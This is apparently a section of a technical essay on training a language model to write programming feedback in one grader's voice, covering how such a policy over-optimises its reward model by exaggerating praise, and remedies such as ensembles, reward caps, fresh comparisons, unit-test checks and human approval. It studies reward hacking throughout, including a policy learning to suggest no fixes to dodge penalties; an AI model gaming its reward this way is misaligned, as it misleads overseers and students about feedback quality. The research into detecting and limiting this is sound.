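The results are strong evidence against judging a method by its own reward model. The finding about accuracy is harder to apply to a grader, because the rejected titles all belonged to other papers and a reward model could often find the winner by checking which title fitted the abstract. This probably explains how the pooled model got 85% right without information about whose title it was. A language model that can write a sensible title can already match titles to abstracts, so a reward model that does this better may add nothing. The ROUGE-1 scores for LoRE, the pooled model and the per-user baseline differ by at most 0.05 points at every size, which suggests that the rewards barely affected the wording.

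A paper's title is also short and mostly determined by the paper's subject, which leaves little room for voice. Rezk and colleagues steered the language model during decoding instead of training it with reinforcement learning, so they couldn't observe a policy improving and then drifting.

Shared words are a coarse measure of voice, too. If "a good plan" in V became "a poor plan", 47 of V's 48 words would still match. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked 30 people to rate how well machine-written summaries suited a given audience, then edit them. The ratings correlated with the number of changes people made at only −0.32. Some participants seemed tired or careless, which would weaken the correlation, but a busy grader may edit the same way.

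### Authorship measures

Pref-LaMP needs a text the person wrote about exactly the same thing, while authorship measures only need other writing by that person. Many of these measures now use an *authorship embedding*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts by the same author.

In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) tested whether a language model can imitate each of 50 bloggers when its prompt contains sample posts or a written profile of the blogger's style. Similarity was measured with an embedding called LUAR. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by different bloggers 0.626. The best imitations scored 0.508 against the blogger's real posts, which is lower than the score for different bloggers and only slightly higher than the 0.484 for posts written without any information about the blogger.

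The prompts had still changed the writing. When Sawant compared the imitations with one another, those of the same blogger were clearly more alike than those of different bloggers, but traces of the language model outweighed this difference. A policy trained on a grader's comments should carry fewer of these traces than a model that only receives a prompt, but its similarity to her writing could stay low for reasons unrelated to her voice. The change in similarity between two checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in training) should therefore be more informative than the score itself.

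LUAR also needs more text than a single feedback comment provides. It gave a same-author pair a higher similarity than a different-author pair 76% of the time when comparing single blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, and 96% of the time with five posts on each side. V has only 48 words, so developers would have to pool many comments. The pooled score could then look fine even if one message in ten resembled E.

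High similarity can also mislead. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six recent language models imitate 100 people who write product reviews. Gemini 3 Pro matched the target author closely enough to count as that author in 29% to 36% of its reviews, while no other model exceeded 3%. But Gemini had copied from the examples in its prompt. To measure copying, the researchers compared sentences across two sets of reviews for each author and found the pair that shared the most three-word phrases. This maximum overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33 between two batches of the author's own reviews and about 0.9 between Gemini's reviews and the examples, even when the prompt told the model not to copy.

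The figure of 0.33 is a useful measure of how much people repeat themselves. The other five models reused their authors' phrases less than the authors did. A grader's stock phrases are part of her voice, so developers should compare how often the policy uses them with how often she does, and treat a large difference in either direction as a warning sign.

Before using one of these measures, developers can test it on human writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested four measures this way. A classifier that decides whether two texts have the same author was right 88% to 91% of the time. Profiles built from countable features, such as types of words, matched a text to the right author 69% to 82% of the time. To run an equivalent test for a grader, developers can mix her comments with a colleague's on the same assignments and see whether the measure can separate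 them.

### Language models as judges of style

A language model can also read a few samples of someone's writing and judge which of two new texts is more like them. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on this task in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, using texts by known authors. The table shows how often each judge, given five samples, picked the right author's text over one by another person on the same or a similar subject.

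| Judge | Student emails and essays | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comparing two texts | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, rating each text from 1 to 5 | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Style embedding | 78.5% | 63.6% |
| Untrained people | 85.4% | – |

The ratings did badly mainly because GPT-4o often gave both texts the same number. When it compared texts in pairs, it did slightly better than the three people who tried the task, though they judged only 100 pairs.

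GPT-4o's accuracy also varied between authors. Cho and colleagues continued with only the ten authors in each dataset that it recognised best, for whom its accuracy was about 97%. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but developers working with one grader can't replace her with someone the judge recognises better. They need to know how well it recognises her, which they can't infer from its average accuracy on other authors.

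People wrote all the texts in this validation, so it doesn't show whether a model judge would reject a caricature. Some later results suggest it might not. When Cho's team used the same judge to compare imitations with the imitated writers' own texts, their best method won 54.5% of comparisons on one dataset and 57% on the other, where a perfect imitation would win half on each. The small excess may be due to chance, but an exaggerated style could also produce it.

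Sawant found a clearer case. A model judge listed five style traits for each blogger, then checked new posts for them. The bloggers' real posts had 43% of the traits on average. Posts written from a language model's profile of the blogger had 54%, so by this measure they were more typical of the blogger than the real ones. The profile and the list of traits came from different language models, but both models had picked out the features easiest to notice and describe. The lists were also unstable, with an average overlap of only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the judge listed a blogger's traits three times. The study used two mid-sized language models and no human judges, so the exact numbers may not carry over to stronger models.

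A model judge does much better when it is told what to look for. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a judge given each person's list of requirements agreed with human raters on the better answer in 97.5% of pairs. But those requirements were about content, and a grader may not be able to list what makes a comment sound like hers.

A language model can't simply stand in for the grader. Gröner and Chiou gave GPT-4o the same kind of editing task as their human participants. For an audience of children, its edited summaries averaged 157 tokens, while the participants' averaged 88. Many participants had just deleted sentences. A simulated grader would have misled developers about how long the summaries should be.

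### A proposed test for one grader

The grader is the only one of these judges who can say what she would approve. The following test is a proposal based on the findings above, not an established procedure.

1. Developers set aside some programs that they won't use in any stage of training, and the grader writes comments on them in her usual way.
2. They save the policy at several checkpoints, including some later than the point where they expect to stop.
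3. A few weeks later, each checkpoint and the SFT model write a message about each of these programs.
4. The grader sees two messages about the same program, without labels and in random order, and picks the one she would rather send. One comes from a checkpoint, and the other is either the SFT model's message or her own.

The comparisons with the SFT model show whether optimisation has helped, and those with her own comments show how much room for improvement is left. If her approval rises and then falls from one checkpoint to the next while the proxy reward keeps rising, the policy has over-optimised. The experiments with gold models tested for the same pattern, but here the grader makes the judgements herself. Given the results on Pref-LaMP, it would also make sense to include messages from a language model given her comments on similar programs in its prompt.

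The delay of a few weeks makes her less likely to remember her own comments, and developers should also remove anything that reveals them. It is better to ask which message she would send than which sounds more like her, because the second question might lead her to choose a message that exaggerates her habits.

Developers can automatically count traits such as encouraging sentences, test cases, words, hedges and repeated openings in thousands of messages, with almost no work for the grader. They should compare the whole distribution with that of her own comments, because averages can hide exaggerated messages like E. One simple measure is the share of messages outside the range that covers 95% of her comments. That share is 5% for her own comments, so 15% for a checkpoint would be a reason to look at those messages. Developers need a fairly large sample to rule out rare exaggerations. If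 none of 300 messages looks like E, the true share of such messages is probably below 1%.

Correctness needs a separate check because the grader's choices reflect both correctness and voice, and she may miss a wrong diagnosis written in a familiar tone. A program can apply the suggested fix and rerun the tests. If the feedback suggests no fix, another instructor can check the diagnosis without knowing which model wrote it. PERSA checked only the verdict, which would miss a fix that fails.

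### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the grader prefers a checkpoint's message to the SFT model's in 60% of pairs. The standard error of a proportion p from n judgements is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 6.9 percentage points for 50 judgements and 3.5 for 200. For a 95% interval, Ma and colleagues use a formula called the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual margin of error in small samples:

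(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| | 50 judgements | 200 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, at 60% | 30 | 120 |
| 95% interval for the true win rate | 46% to 72% | 53% to 67% |
| Chance of at least that many wins if she has no preference | 10% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a statistically significant result if the true rate is 60% | 24% | 79% |

With 50 judgements, a win rate of 60% doesn't show that the policy has improved, and the grader may slightly prefer the SFT model. With 200 judgements, the same win rate makes an improvement very likely, though it could be small. Fifty are enough when the preference is strong, since a win rate of 80% would have an interval of 67% to 89%.

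Differences between checkpoints are harder to measure. If one checkpoint wins 60% of its comparisons with the SFT model and a later one wins 50%, the ten-point drop has a margin of error of 19 points with 50 judgements each, and still 10 points with 200 each. Having the grader compare the two checkpoints directly takes fewer judgements. If she prefers the earlier one 60% of the time, 200 judgements in total give a margin of about 7 points.

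Picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate also selects for luck. If five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the SFT model and each gets 50 judgements, the highest of the five win rates will average about 58%. Developers should therefore confirm the winner with new judgements on other programs. A reasonable plan is to collect 50 judgements for each of four checkpoints, to find the rough shape of the curve, and then 200 more for the most promising one. At a minute each, the 400 judgements would take the grader nearly seven hours, which she could spread over several weeks.

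The intervals assume that the judgements are independent. Two hundred choices about ten programs would give developers less information than one choice about each of two hundred programs, because a checkpoint that handles one of the ten badly would lose many comparisons for the same reason. The grader's slips pull the win rate towards 50%. If she slips on 10% of choices, a recorded rate of 60% corresponds to a true preference of about 62.5%, and if she slips on 20%, to about 67%. Her slips can therefore hide a real difference between two models, but if they are random, they won't make her appear to favour one of them.

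## Ways to limit drift

When the grader's approval stops rising, developers can constrain the policy, change how they use the reward model's scores, collect different comparisons, or stop using the reward model for some decisions. In the example with P, V and E, training at β = 0.5 without any of these remedies produces a policy that gives E to 64% of students, with a mean true value of −0.30.

### Restraining the policy

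The easiest remedy is a larger KL penalty. In the example, the best setting is β = 1.4, which cuts E's share to 7% and raises the mean true value to 0.53. But 38% of students still get P, because the penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including the useful shift from P to V. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping training sooner.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes stopping early on the basis of fresh human ratings as simple but expensive. A single grader would have to make the several hours of judgements estimated in the previous section, and repeat some of them after each new training run. A less time-consuming rule is to stop when a countable trait, such as the number of encouraging sentences per message, leaves the range found in her own comments, but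 this only protects the traits that developers thought to count.

Training only some layers restricts which parameters change, but not how far the model's feedback can drift. Even a small adapter can learn to open every message with three compliments if the reward model favours them. PERSA scored slightly higher on style than adapters in every layer (96.2 against 96.0), but that doesn't show whether the restriction delays over-optimisation.

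Developers can also keep training the policy to imitate the grader's comments while it learns from her choices. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows theoretically that the imitation loss guards against an unfavourable reward model that still fits the comparisons. Imitation also pulls the policy towards a better target than a KL penalty does, because the grader's own comments look like V, while the reference policy still writes P more often than V. This needs no extra work from her if she has old comments, though the policy will also imitate the ones she rushed.

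### Several reward models instead of one

The grader's choices between V and P don't determine E's score, so reward models that fit those choices equally well can give E different scores. An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained reward models, and developers can make it pessimistic by lowering the score of any message that those models score differently.

Suppose each of five members has learned a different one of the five explanations in the earlier table of predictions. One counts encouraging sentences, for example, and another only checks for a working fix. All five score P at 0 and V at 1.10, but their scores for E range from −1.10 to 3.66.

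| How developers score E | E's score | Share of E at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model that counts encouraging sentences | 3.30 | 64% |
| Average of the five models | 1.97 | 11% |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Lowest of the five scores | −1.10 | 0.03% |

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these three ways of combining scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs, and the main experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters each. In one version, the researchers added noise by reversing 25% of the labels. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two pessimistic methods showed no over-optimisation. Plain averaging over-optimised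 when the labels were noisy, since one member's very high score can still lift the average.

With PPO, pessimism alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then finished with a much lower gold score.

The noise in that test represented disagreement between annotators, which doesn't arise with a single grader. A grader who reversed 25% of her choices at random would give the same answer to a repeated pair only 62.5% of the time. Most graders are probably more consistent than that, so the clean-label figure may be closer to what a single grader could expect.

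Her larger problem is that she never compared E with anything, which reversing labels doesn't imitate. Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the same pairs, starting from the same pretrained model, and varied only the random starting values of the scalar head and the order of the training data. If the members are trained only on forty choices like V against P, and encouragement is the easiest difference for that pretrained model to pick up, all five may learn to count encouraging sentences. Each would then give E 3.30, so the variance would be zero, the lowest score would equal the average, and E's share would stay at 64%. The members can agree on a wrong result because their agreement shows only that training gives the same result each time.

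Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, tested how much shared pretraining matters when reward models are combined in an ensemble. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 drafts more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's winners, so ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. Both worked better than a single reward model.

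Some errors persisted even in the varied ensembles. Policies trained to write good summaries became too wordy, those trained for factual accuracy became too brief, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers. A grader would notice such exaggerations, but pessimism couldn't prevent them because every model in the ensemble made the same mistake.

Preference comparisons determine only the difference between two responses' scores, so the reward models in an ensemble can each have a different zero point. To make their scores comparable, Eisenstein's team added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. In their experiments, taking the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than taking the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation.

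An ensemble takes no extra time from the grader, but scoring each draft with five models takes about five times as much computing. To reduce this, *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages many scores from one reward model. It scores each draft under six differently worded instructions and repeats the last step with parts of the scoring head randomly switched off. Twelve such repeats add only 7% to the running time, though six instructions still multiply the work by six. In a small PPO test, the gold score kept rising with PIRA, while with an ordinary reward model it rose and then fell. Most of PIRA's gain in accuracy came from telling the reward model what to judge. On one dataset, adding an instruction raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and averaging raised it to 75.5%. All the averaged scores come from the same trained network, so if it has learned that more praise is better, averaging won't correct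 that.

An ensemble may be most useful to a grader for choosing what to compare next. Messages that its members disagree on are good candidates.

### Limiting what a trait can earn

Developers can also cap the reward at a level they consider good enough. If the cap is V's score of 1.10, E no longer scores higher than V. At β = 0.5, the policy then writes P 14% of the time, V 84% and E 2%. Even a much smaller β can't raise E's share above 2.5%, because V and E score the same and so keep the reference policy's ratio of 39 to 1.

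A softer limit replaces each score with the predicted probability that the grader would choose the message over a fixed alternative. With P as the alternative, the new scores are 0.50 for P, 0.75 for V and 0.96 for E. These scores cover a narrower range, so β has to be smaller too. A β of 0.114 favours V over P as strongly as before and gives E a share of 13%.

| Setting | P | V | E | Mean true value |
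|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, β = 0.5 | 5% | 31% | 64% | −0.30 |
| No limit, β = 1.4 | 38% | 55% | 7% | 0.53 |
| Probability of beating P, β = 0.114 | 13% | 75% | 13% | 0.69 |
| Cap at V's score, β = 0.5 | 14% | 84% | 2% | 0.90 |

Both limits depend on a choice that developers can get wrong. With the cap at 2.20 instead of 1.10, E's share is 16%. With the cap at 0.55, P's share rises to 33% because V's reward is lower. If developers measure the softer limit against V instead of P, E's share rises to 42%, because the sigmoid is steepest around the comparison message and so strongly rewards going beyond V.

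The scores of the grader's own comments are a sensible guide for setting a cap. But the zero point can differ between programs, so developers should measure each score from a baseline for that program, such as the average score of the reference policy's drafts. A cap set this way also removes any incentive to write better comments than the grader usually does, which matters if she would like better ones.

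Moskovitz and colleagues set a separate limit for each component of a reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for example whether both lines asked a question. They first found each component's limit, the level beyond which their evaluation score began to fall. Their most successful method then kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while bringing each component to its limit. Throughout training, it raised the weight of any component below its limit and lowered the weight of any component above it, to below zero if necessary.

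This method beat PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Limits 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic measures, so no people judged the text. The researchers also acknowledge that the method needs some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted it to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to find the limit.

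A grader's old comments could supply such limits with little effort, because a program can count her encouraging sentences and test cases. But Moskovitz's limits apply to averages, and an average can stay within its limit even when some messages are like E. The limit has to apply to each message, for instance by giving no credit for encouraging sentences after the first.

### New comparisons on the policy's current messages

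Caps and pessimistic scores work around the reward model's mistake about E without correcting it. The grader can correct it by comparing E with V. Given her true values, she would choose V about 89% of the time, but the reward model predicts 10%. The log loss gives more weight to choices to which the model gave a low probability, so her first choice of V over E has 3.6 times the effect of another choice of V over P. If the reward model matched her true values exactly, the policy at β = 0.5 would write V 85% of the time and E 0.03% of the time.

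The reward model has to be able to represent the grader's preferences. Suppose it can only add a fixed amount for each encouraging sentence, and V beat P in thirty of forty comparisons. If developers add ten comparisons of E with V, nine of them won by V, the best fit drops from 1.10 points per encouraging sentence to about 0.10. This removes most of E's advantage, but also nearly all of V's advantage over P. A model that can learn a preferred amount of encouragement can score E lower and still keep V well ahead of P.

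The timing of comparisons matters because the reference policy rarely writes E. If the grader compares two of that policy's drafts, the chance that one is V and the other E is 0.8%. The chance rises to 15% after training at β = 1 and to 39% after training at β = 0.5. Comparing the current policy's drafts therefore finds the exaggerations that training has produced, without anyone guessing them in advance. Woodrow's team collected choices this way after each assignment.

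In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated reward model training and policy optimisation over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, they trained a new reward model on those labels, and PPO trained the policy against it. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

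Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most reliable option. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A grader who has found too many messages like E should therefore expect better results from a fresh start than from more training of the same policy.

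At a minute per choice, 1,000 comparisons would take her nearly 17 hours per round. She could manage perhaps fifty, and nobody has tested whether rounds that small are enough. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models. Because a gold model's preferences stay fixed, testing with one makes pooling old and new choices look safer than it would be for a person whose standards shift during a term.

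### Updating the reward model without the grader

R2M, a method developed by Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model throughout training without new human choices. Besides the text of each response, the reward model receives the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the text. After each policy update, R2M takes several responses to the same prompt and trains a small part of the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores further apart.

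The researchers added R2M to RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each response's score with the average of the others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 30.2% to 38.2%, and its responses became slightly shorter. On summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. R2M added little computing because most of the reward model stayed frozen.

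These are good results for a general assistant, but R2M can't detect that a grader dislikes E. Given P, V and E, it would label E the winner and P the loser, then train the reward model to prefer E more strongly. Huang's comparisons show that learning from self-made labels can do harm. Updating only the scoring head, without the hidden states, lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M may help a mostly accurate reward model keep up with a changing policy, but correcting a consistent mistake about one person's taste still requires that person's judgement.

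### Checking correctness separately

When one score covers both correctness and style, as in the reward model that Ranjan and colleagues trained, one quality can make up for the other. A reward model that counts encouraging sentences gives V 1.10 points whether its fix is right or wrong, which is more than it gives P.

In a programming course, developers can use unit tests instead of the reward model to decide whether a message's suggested fix is correct. They apply the fix to the student's program, run the course's tests, and use the reward model to score voice only in messages whose fixes pass. With best-of-n, they discard the failures before choosing a winner. With PPO, they give every failure the same low score, however well it is written. The grader can then judge voice among correct messages, which removes correctness as a confound in her comparisons.

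Some evidence from teaching supports the use of tests. In a study cited by Ranjan and colleagues, Hagit Gabbay and Anat Cohen found that a language model's feedback in a large online programming course helped to detect errors but was often inaccurate without test results to ground it.

The check needs careful design, because the policy can learn to satisfy it in unhelpful ways. P can't fail because it suggests no fix, so a policy penalised heavily for failures may learn to stop suggesting fixes. Developers can prevent this by requiring a fix wherever the grader would normally give one. Wrong advice can also pass the check if a language model edits the program, because the model may repair the mistake properly anyway. The model should therefore make only the change that the message describes.

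Constrained training is a similar option for subjects without unit tests. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum scores for secondary objectives while the policy maximises a main one. A minimum suits correctness well, but if a learned model scores correctness, the policy can exploit that model's errors too. The policy can also make individual mistakes while its average score stays above the minimum.

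### Letting the grader approve each message

If the grader reads every message before it goes out, a bad policy takes up her time but needn't affect her students. With 200 students and the policy trained at β = 1, she would see about 26 messages like E and 59 like P. At 20 seconds a message, reading all 200 would take a little over an hour. Each message she rewrites also gives developers a comparison between her version and the policy's current output, made when she has most reason to think about it.

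Approval is a weaker signal than it looks, since many teachers never edit the AI feedback they review. If the praise increases a little each week, the grader may also get used to it. Developers could occasionally add a message like E to the queue, marked so that the system can't send it, to check that the grader is still reading closely.

### The case for less optimisation

All these remedies make the system more complicated, and a department might do better to optimise less. Imitation alone produced most of PERSA's gain in style. In tests by Rezk's team, putting a researcher's own titles in the prompt worked better than every reward model when the language model was large enough. Neither method uses a reward model, so there is none to exploit, and a grader who dislikes the result can change the examples.

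Using a reward model to choose among a few drafts limits the damage its mistakes can do. In the example, keeping the highest-scoring of four drafts gives a mean true value of 0.87, compared with 0.53 for the best KL penalty, and comes close to the result with a perfectly placed cap. Eisenstein's team likewise note that best-of-n tends to beat reinforcement learning when the policy stays close to its starting point.

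The main reply is that the grader's choices may contain information that her writing doesn't, such as which of the policy's habits annoy her. Woodrow's comparison-trained model received higher ratings for insight in the blind study, which supports this, although extra training data may explain some of the gain.

Developers can test whether this is true of a particular grader before they train a policy on her choices. For each of a few dozen programs, they have the SFT model write five drafts, use the reward model to pick the best of the first four, and ask the grader to choose between that draft and the fifth without telling her which is which. If the reward model ranked drafts exactly as she does, she would choose its pick 80% of the time, or 74% if she made a mistake on one choice in ten. A result near 50% would suggest that the reward model has learned little about her preferences among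 the SFT model's drafts, and training a policy harder against it would mostly add risk.
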